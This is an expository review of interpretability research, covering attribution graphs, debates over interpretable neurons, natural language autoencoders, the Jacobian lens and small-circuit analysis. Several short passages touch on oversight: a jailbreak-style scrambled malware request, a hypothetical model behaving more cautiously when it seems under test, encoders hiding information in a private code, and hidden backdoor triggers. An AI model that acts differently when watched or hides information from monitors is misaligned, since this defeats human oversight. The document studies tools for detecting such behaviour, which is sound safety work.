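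An *attribution graph* maps the patched model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. The strength of each connection is the activation of its source multiplied by a weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming connections. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. The smaller graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains four fifths of the behaviour that the full graph explains.

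### Tracing a question about Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model uses a two-step route, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a one-step shortcut of the kind it could have learned by memorising a similar sentence. In the two-step route, features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that promotes naming a capital city, and this group and the Texas features jointly promote "Austin".

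Two groups of features can act jointly to activate another feature. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the "Austin" feature stays at zero unless its total input exceeds 4. A Texas feature with an activation of 5 and a connecting weight of 0.6 contributes 3, and the capital-naming group contributes 2. Neither contribution is enough alone, but their total of 5 activates the "Austin" feature.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on Claude itself. They had labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects, which made it harder to adjust their interpretation to match the results. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the capital-naming group hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-naming group, Claude gave completions that weren't capitals.

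In the most convincing test, the researchers collected the California features from the same question asked about Oakland. They then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This result would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised the sentence about Dallas. When they swapped in places that are not US states, some features had to be activated more strongly to change the answer.

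Ameisen and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum at around 92, and another computes its last digit, 5, from the final 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place and kept the tens digit. That fits the explanation, but suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92.

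### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though this is a rough judgement of their own method. Their published examples come from the successes, and even in those, the findings cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

Error nodes measure more directly what is missing. In one representative graph from the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens through traceable paths. The rest came from error nodes, which nobody can interpret. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the traceable share was 37%.

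Cross-layer features improve this score partly by shortening the paths, but that can hide real steps. In a prompt about Copenhagen, the separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly strengthening each other, while the cross-layer graph collapsed this into features at the first layer. If the original model also has this back-and-forth, the cross-layer graph misrepresents the model's computation.

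To test more generally whether the patched model works like the original, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers, and larger dictionaries had worse errors in the size of the effects. The individual case studies were also fairly lenient tests, because the researchers usually changed a whole group of features at once, tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect.

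Some failures come from copying the attention patterns without explaining them. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to it because the word "Aunt" matched. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap by explaining attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and adding these interactions to the graphs.

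Another failure matters more for the long-term goal. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling and capitals to ask Claude for malware, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why. They note that the transcoder was trained on more typical text. But the method is weakest on prompts like this, which people write on purpose to get around a model's safeguards.

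The labels can be wrong too. Looking only at ordinary example texts, the researchers thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding 6 and 9. They found the mistake by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The same check isn't possible for refusals, because nobody can run every request a model might refuse. A label can also be too broad. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", and although many features looked like "say 'during'" features, none was active on all twelve prompts.

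Other groups have since taken up the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for models with public weights, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests of such a library on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and Goodfire, published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. The site also lists SAEs for much larger models, such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Other researchers use the features to study a network's overall organisation. Deng and Jin's *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* maps which features are active together in two small Gemma 3 models, using methods neuroscientists apply to brain networks. These projects make the results easier to check, but an attribution graph still describes only one prompt.

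### Using the network's own neurons

All these tools rest on the assumption that single neurons are too muddled to study, and evidence supported it. The median neuron in Anthropic's 2023 one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started the same year counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) argues that circuit researchers had been using the wrong baseline. Earlier comparisons with SAEs had used the output of an MLP layer, which mixes together the activations of its neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations themselves, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of scoring each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

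They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the correct next word is "does" and not "do". They replaced every activation outside the circuit with its average and measured how much of the gap between the right and wrong verbs' scores remained. For example, suppose the gap is 5 points in the full model and 1 point when every activation is replaced with its average. If the gap is 4.6 points with only the circuit intact, the circuit's faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. A circuit of about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on this test and on a reverse test that disables only the circuit.

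Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas experiment. Their program picked out 257 influential neurons, and they selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude. Suppressing the Texas neurons made Llama name capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state. The two studies reached much the same explanation using different models and tools, but the results are not fully independent, because Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons by hand and already knew what the groups should be.

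Ameisen and colleagues had found otherwise in 2025, when transcoders clearly outperformed neurons on all their measures. But they set weak neurons to zero before making the comparison. Arora and colleagues object that the simplest test would swap the learned features for neurons and keep the rest of the method the same.

### The claim that networks are already clean

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* turned this technical dispute into a public one in October 2026. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate *poles*. It estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and roughly 2–4% are not yet understood.

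These percentages depend on judgements about what counts as one job and how weak an activation to include. For instance, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata warns against treating the figures as precise, but included them partly because early readers felt lost without a rough number.

Cammarata explains most cases where a neuron seems to respond to unrelated things as *recursive generalization*, in which the neuron gradually responds to more things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might conclude that the network had grouped unrelated things.

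The essay also reinterprets the field's best-known example of a neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things, one in an image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that this neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of the magazine's report. If so, the neuron responds to a single feature, and it seemed confusing because researchers described it in terms of objects. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found another circuit, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought that later neurons recovered the car feature from this combination, but Cammarata now says that none do.

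Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give a similar example from Llama 3.1 8B, where one neuron is active for questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of a Gospel. The inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. They therefore looked at what neurons add to the output, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with a neuron having several functions, as long as it performs them on different inputs.

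Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire published more systematic tests in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token to only a few of its many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in those groups to zero at each step raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron tested. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since even the vague description "ships" would separate passages about the Titanic from most random ones.

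A stricter test disabled a neuron and replaced its activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage, but only in the range where the neuron is strongly active. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

### The objections

The summary of MIT Technology Review's report also gives the views of three critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but thought it didn't significantly change the outlook for interpretability.

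Potts made this criticism before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements, which answer part of it. There is now good evidence that many neurons have short, useful descriptions. Hilton's objection is harder to answer with such evidence, because describing a neuron doesn't explain what the model does with it. For the same reason, the 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be true. The 0.01% is best read as a strong opinion rather than a measurement, though, because there is no agreed unit for "inner workings".

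*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), presents the most detailed objection. Tigges and colleagues had measured sparsity in one model, so the group measured it in 23. It allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted the neurons the model needed per token. Larger models needed more neurons per token, although these made up a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token rose about twentyfold.

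| Model family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

The group also found that Goodfire's figure leaves out neurons that are always on. Including them raises the share of the model's active neurons kept under the same rule from 7.8% to about 18%. The group plans to test whether 90% of neuron poles have one main function, but hasn't done so yet.

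### From legible neurons to an understood model

If Cammarata is right, researchers would benefit even without understanding the whole network. Because a neuron is part of the model, they would not need a copy that might work differently from the original, or an error node that hides what the copy missed. Neurons also take no extra training to obtain, although describing them still takes work. They are already useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons using an AI agent or a simple similarity search. These neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers but steered a model about as well as trained methods.

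The number of neurons is still a problem. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for a token. If 2–4% of them were not understood, as in Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B, roughly 6,000 to 11,000 neurons would be unexplained at every token. There are even more connections between neurons. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to preserve a little over 80% of the model's preference for the right verb when choosing between "does" and "do", one of the simplest language tasks. They say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and are working on programs that group and describe the neurons automatically. Cammarata considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

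The small average effect of weak activations does not make them safe to ignore. A 2.9% rise in loss is averaged over ordinary text and could hide a large change on a few unusual inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) compares the Goodfire results with the field's original aims, which included anticipating harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen. To anticipate such behaviour, researchers need to know what the neurons will do together in situations outside the examples used to describe them.

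Suppose one neuron detects text that looks like an exam and another makes the model more cautious. Both descriptions could be accurate, and neither would sound alarming. But if the first neuron activates the second, the model behaves more cautiously when it seems to be under test than in normal use. A complete list of neuron descriptions would not reveal this. Somebody would have to examine the connection between the two neurons, and know which of the model's many connections to examine.

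## Translating a model's activations into words

Two methods that Anthropic published in 2026 translate an activation directly into words, instead of describing neurons or features one at a time. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) writes a few short paragraphs about the activation, and the *Jacobian lens* produces a ranked list of single words. Their outputs are far easier to read than an attribution graph, but it is hard to tell which parts are true.

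### How a natural language autoencoder works

Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and then tries to rebuild it, but the compressed version is English text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) makes each NLA from two copies of the model being studied. The *verbalizer* receives one activation, h, in place of a token and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* receives only that explanation, not h or the passage the model was reading, and turns it back into an activation, ĥ.

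Training adjusts both copies to reduce the same error:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − m‖²)

where m is the mean activation. Guessing the mean every time gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. For example, if the average squared distance is 0.5 from the activations to their mean and 0.15 from the activations to their reconstructions, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7.

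A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a token. So the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarise what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This training gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

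In the second stage, the verbalizer writes new explanations without using the summaries, and the reconstructor turns them into activations. Reinforcement learning makes explanations that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely, while a penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its starting point. The reconstructor also learns to predict activations from the new explanations. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

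In the first stage, the verbalizer learned to write from another model's guesses about what a model might be thinking. An explanation that sounds like a report of thoughts may get its tone from those guesses, which limits what we can infer from its style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

### Checks against other methods

The training objective doesn't require explanations to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without the first stage, the explanations became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The two copies could also develop a private code that hides information in ordinary-looking words. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

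The explanations also generally agreed with the SAE features active on the same text, although they were often more specific than the features could confirm. In one case, Claude ignored a wrong answer from a rigged tool. The NLA's explanation was that Claude had already worked out the sum itself, and an attribution graph supported this.

Experiments that change the model's activations give stronger evidence. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to rhyme with "rabbit", and the NLA's explanation of the activation at the end of that line mentions rabbits. The researchers edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to Claude's activation. With enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became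 the most common rhymes. But the method worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

Since the edited explanation contained the word "mouse", the steering might just have promoted that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Claude for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, which altered only what it said about the reward, and steered with the difference. Claude gave odd numbers more often than after steering in a random direction. This is good evidence that the explanation captured something Claude was using. However, the behaviour is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

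Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether explanations from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) contain information that a model has but doesn't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess when a book was written, a blogger's age or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, Qwen guessed better from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the text. The NLA therefore brought out knowledge that Qwen couldn't state. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a more capable reader could have got the same information without the NLA.

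### False claims in fluent text

NLA explanations contain many false claims about the text the model is reading. One explanation of the carrot poem included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. To study such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the checkable claims in explanations and compare them with the original text. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specific details, and most false claims were related to the subject. For instance, an explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a Korean chronicle that wasn't in the passage. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens.

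The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though reconstruction improved. This may be because false claims can still help reconstruction. In the Korean example, naming the wrong chronicle still indicates that the passage is about Korean history, which helps the reconstructor produce roughly the right activation. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, reconstruction worsened most without the true claims, less without related false ones, and least without unrelated false ones. These patterns held on average but were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

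Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this a general objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Accurate reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that it describes the activation correctly. Similarly, a passport number identifies its holder without describing them.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured this gap in an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The test runs an explanation and an alternative text through the reconstructor and checks which output is closer to the real activation. When the alternatives were explanations of activations from other conversations, the right explanation came closer in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then used alternatives that differed from the explanation in a single claim, which another model had changed to something absent from the conversation.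 The original came closer in only 60.2% of these comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. With 35 conversations, the 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, which includes 50%, so the reconstructor may not have detected the false claims at all.

The geometry explains why a small falsehood barely increases the reconstruction error. The reconstructor's output was already 22 degrees away from the true activation, and changing one token moved it by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. At an exact right angle, the total error would rise only to about 22.06 degrees.

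The 60.2% may understate what the reconstructor can do. Denamganaï treated the NLA's own explanations as true, but if some of their claims were already false, some edits only replaced one false claim with another. The test also covers only claims about the conversation, which a person could check by reading it. It provides no evidence about claims about the model's plans or beliefs.

Bazzani and Mossing found two further signs that reconstruction is a poor measure of usefulness. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no explanation, still reached an FVE of 0.64, so an NLA could score well largely by quoting the passage. The explanations also became less useful on two of the tests as training went on, even though reconstruction kept improving. One of these tests required the explanation to mention a plausible technique for a maths problem that Qwen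 had solved without writing out any steps.

### Attempts to reduce the errors

Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding the verbalizer for true claims and penalising it for false ones, with another model as the judge. When they did this throughout training, the explanations made fewer false claims mainly because they became vague. For example, one passage was an announcement for a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The NLA trained with the extra reward described an "academic event" in a "likely university setting", which is less likely to be false but also less informative. Using the reward only for a short final phase of training made the claims more accurate with little added vagueness.

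This reward doesn't cover claims about the model's inner state, which matter most for oversight. Bazzani and Mossing instructed the judge to neither reward nor penalize these claims, because it could compare a claim only with the text and its likely continuations. An NLA could learn to describe documents accurately and still invent motives for the model.

Other researchers have changed the method itself. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the source text from an activation, then have a separate model answer questions about the reconstruction, which people can inspect. Across six kinds of text, this recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist and up to 9.3 points more of the details than the best earlier method. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) includes tests on stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, where researchers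 know exactly what an activation should contain and don't need a judge. Both projects again measure accuracy on content that researchers can check.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's second method measures how a small change in an activation would affect what the model outputs later, and it needs no extra language model. Suppose raising one number in a middle layer by 0.01 raises a number in the last layer by 0.02 on one prompt and by 0.04 on another. The derivatives are 2 and 4, and their average is 3. A *Jacobian* is a table of such derivatives for every pair of numbers in the two layers.

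In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's researchers averaged the Jacobians over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for all t′ ≥ t

Here h(t) is the activation at token t in the chosen layer, and h_final(t′) is the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one. To read an activation, they compute

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

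The function *norm* rescales the result, and W is the table the model uses to convert its last layer's output into a score for each token. The softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

Averaging over many prompts separates the model's general tendency to put a concept into words from how it uses that concept in a single prompt. An older method, the *logit lens*, leaves out J and applies W directly. This works well in the last few layers but is less reliable in earlier ones, where the model represents concepts along different directions.

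Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives a simple example. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal first. The lens shows the word "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Swapping "France" for "China" likewise changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency.

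The lens covers only a small part of an activation, but that part strongly affects what the model reports. The researchers split the representations of concepts into a part made up of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's lens part brought the new concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

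Anthropic invited an outside researcher to assess the work, and *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* reports that the reviewer's group reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer was particularly persuaded by tests on questions like the one about the spider. In the middle layers, swapping the intermediate concept worked better than swapping the answer, which would be surprising if the two directions merely overlapped. *J-Lens*, a report of a failed replication, found that the logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers of a GPT-2 model. The J-lens clearly doesn't work equally well on every network, though the difference may be because GPT-2 is much smaller and older than the other models.

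### The J++ lens

Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are noisy, possibly because errors build up as the derivatives pass back through the network. *R-lens* reduces these errors by treating some of the network's nonlinear steps as constants during the calculation. On the token "Jordan" in "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the word "basketball" appeared at layer 4 with R-lens and at layer 20 with the original lens. R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models tested.

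Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, include this improvement in their J++ lens and deal with another source of noise. The original lens gives equal weight to every token position, although the derivatives at some positions are very unreliable. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster and combines them with learned weights:

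J₊₊ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + wₙJₙ

Suppose three clusters of equal size give derivatives of 3, 3 and −20, and the last is mostly noise. A plain average gives about −4.7. Setting the third weight to zero and the others to one half gives 3. In practice, the learned weights mostly discard clusters that produce poor readings. A final filter removes words that appear for spurious reasons.

The result is still one table per layer, so it can directly replace the original lens. In preliminary tests by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier version.

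### Cost, range and errors

*Activation oracles* are a related approach, in which a model learns to answer questions about an activation, such as what language a text is in. They need training examples with known answers, whereas an NLA can learn from unlabelled activations. They are useful when researchers already know what to ask.

| Method | Main cost | What it can express | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
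| Natural language autoencoder | Training two copies of the model; hundreds of tokens for each activation | Full sentences on any subject | Fluent false claims |
| Activation oracle | Training a model on questions with known answers | Answers to the researcher's questions | Confident false answers that can depend on the wording |
| Jacobian lens | Computing one table for each layer | Single tokens | Irrelevant words and missing concepts |

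NLAs take much more compute than the Jacobian lens. For Gemma 3 27B, the second stage of NLA training took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. The reviewer's group fitted a rough Jacobian lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using eight H200 chips and only four prompts. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript at one layer would take 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. *Anthropic's J-Lens* found that using the lens to monitor a small set of words in GPT-2 medium added almost no overhead to running the model.

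Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the compute NLAs need by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and explaining the average. This helped reveal when Qwen was making up information, since the signs were spread over the whole invented passage. But it made a secret word harder to recover, because that signal was concentrated at one token.

The lens takes less compute partly because it expresses less. It might show "fake" without indicating whether the model regards a document, the user or its own answer as fake. What it can express also depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean", and the reviewer's group saw them appear when sentences were ambiguous. An English vocabulary may have no single token for the same idea. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this method to longer phrases by scoring a list of candidates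 against the activation.

An NLA's errors are harder to spot because they come in complete, plausible sentences. The verbalizer is a language model, so it could also infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Activation oracles have the same weakness, and the question also influences what they invent. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one about a request to get past electronic locks, it made up an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. Rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by about 10%.

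Methods that rely on words may also miss information that a model cannot express in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which a model might be unable to describe even when other methods can detect it. This limitation matters more for the long-term goal, because nobody knows whether these methods could put a hostile system's plans into words.

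### How to use the explanations

Anthropic uses NLAs to look for suspicions and motives that its models don't state, but treats the results as leads to investigate. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns that the explanations "can be wrong" and advises reading them for themes instead of relying on single claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to claims that recur across several tokens. The reviewer similarly considers the Jacobian lens a good source of hypotheses but a weaker way to confirm them.

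The evidence for trusting themes and repeated claims comes entirely from claims about the text, and it is unknown whether the same rules work for claims about a model's reasoning. A mistaken idea about a model's motives could also appear as a theme and be repeated, particularly if the verbalizer learned it from the summaries in the first stage of training.

Anthropic therefore tries to confirm findings with independent methods before fully trusting them. Agreement between an NLA and a Jacobian lens is only limited support, because the reviewer expects both to depend on the structure of the model's vocabulary. Evidence from outside the activations is more convincing. For example, NLA explanations suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was answering an English prompt in Russian because it had inferred that the user was a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found training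 examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

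## Attempts to understand a small model completely

Attribution graphs and written translations of activations give partial views of very large models. Some researchers instead study small networks or narrow behaviours, where they can hope to explain every step and test the explanation strictly. By mid-2026, the largest language model that anyone had split completely into simple parts had 67 million parameters. But explaining a model is much harder than splitting it, and in January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported that it had failed to fully explain a network with 432 parameters.

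### Testing whether an explanation is complete

Researchers *ablate* part of a network by replacing its activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. If they ablate everything outside a proposed circuit and the behaviour survives, the circuit is *sufficient*. If they ablate only the circuit and the behaviour breaks down, the circuit is *necessary*. A model with two copies of a circuit can do the task with either, so each copy is sufficient but neither is necessary.

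Researchers usually replace an activation with its average, but this can make a circuit look better than it is. Suppose half of a model's inputs are easy and half are hard. The table gives made-up numbers for the right answer's lead over the wrong one.

| Input | From the circuit | From a part outside it | Full model | Outside part averaged | Outside part copied from a random input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
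| Easy | 5 | −3 | 2 | 5 | 2 or 8 |
| Hard | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | −2 or 4 |

When the part outside the circuit is averaged to zero, the model is always right, so the circuit seems sufficient. But when the part's activation is instead copied from a random input, the model gets half of the hard inputs wrong. Only the random replacement shows that the model needs this part.

*Causal Scrubbing*, published by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research in 2022, applies random replacement to every claim in an explanation at once. In its main example, a network receives three numbers. The explanation is that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, part D checks whether either is, and part C and the third number don't matter. If this is right, researchers should be able to swap A's activation on (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are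 both above 3. They can't swap B's activations on these inputs, since 6 is above 3 and 0 is not. C's activation can come from any input. Researchers make all the permitted swaps together, repeat this many times, and compare the network's average performance with its original performance. The test can miss wrong explanations because it checks only whether each part groups the inputs as described.

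Gao noted in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests. On a typical scale, this means that the altered model does no better than if the swaps had removed all the relevant information. Because the swaps happen together, a few wrong claims can ruin the output, so a mostly correct explanation can still score zero. No explanation is yet complete and accurate enough for a model to run on it. Easier versions of the tests give positive scores, such as the 73% repair that Tigges and colleagues measured for single neurons.

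### Twenty-six attention heads for one name

The usual baseline for this work is a circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They studied how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model, finishes a line like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

They traced this to 26 of the model's 144 attention *heads*, the units in an attention layer that each copy information between tokens in their own pattern. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Others use that signal to make later heads, called name movers, attend less to "John", so the name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

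In the full model, the right name's score beat the other name's by 3.56 on average. When Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value, the lead was about 3.10, or 87% of the original. They then removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model to see whether the two still matched. The two matched when the researchers chose the heads at random, but when they searched for the most damaging choice, the gap rose to as much as 3.09, nearly the whole lead. The full model must therefore have other ways to do the task, some of which the researchers had already found. Disabling all three name movers reduced the lead by only 5%, because backup heads took over. This self-repair later discouraged Google DeepMind's team from seeking complete explanations.

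The circuit did help to predict a mistake. Since it works by detecting repetition, repeating both names should cause errors. After an extra sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit.

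Their account also leaves out the MLP layers, although the model couldn't do the task when they disabled every MLP layer after the first. They took the averages used for ablation from similar sentences with three different names, so the ablated parts still supplied information about the sentence's structure.

### Training models with few connections

In an ordinary language model, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron has thousands of connections. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They lowered the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily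 spread a concept over many other parts of the model.

The models learned from Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, a program searched for the smallest circuit by minimising

task loss + k × (number of parts kept)

where k sets how strongly to favour small circuits. It replaced every other part with its average over the whole training distribution, which is stricter than averaging over similar sentences. The target loss was 0.15, which roughly means giving the right answer a probability of 86%.

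These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits passed both basic tests. Gao says that half a dozen neurons and attention channels are enough to explain behaviours roughly as complex as the 2022 task, whereas the 26 heads in the older circuit contain 1,664 channels. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is a little unfair, because Wang and colleagues were explaining a model that already existed.

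### How one model closes a quotation

Python programmers can put text in single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. One sparse model predicts the matching mark with a circuit of 12 parts and 9 connections.

In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on either kind of opening mark, so it shows where the quotation began. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one, showing which kind it is. The next nine layers play no role in the circuit. In a later attention layer, one head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the text. The model then writes a double mark if the copied signal is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

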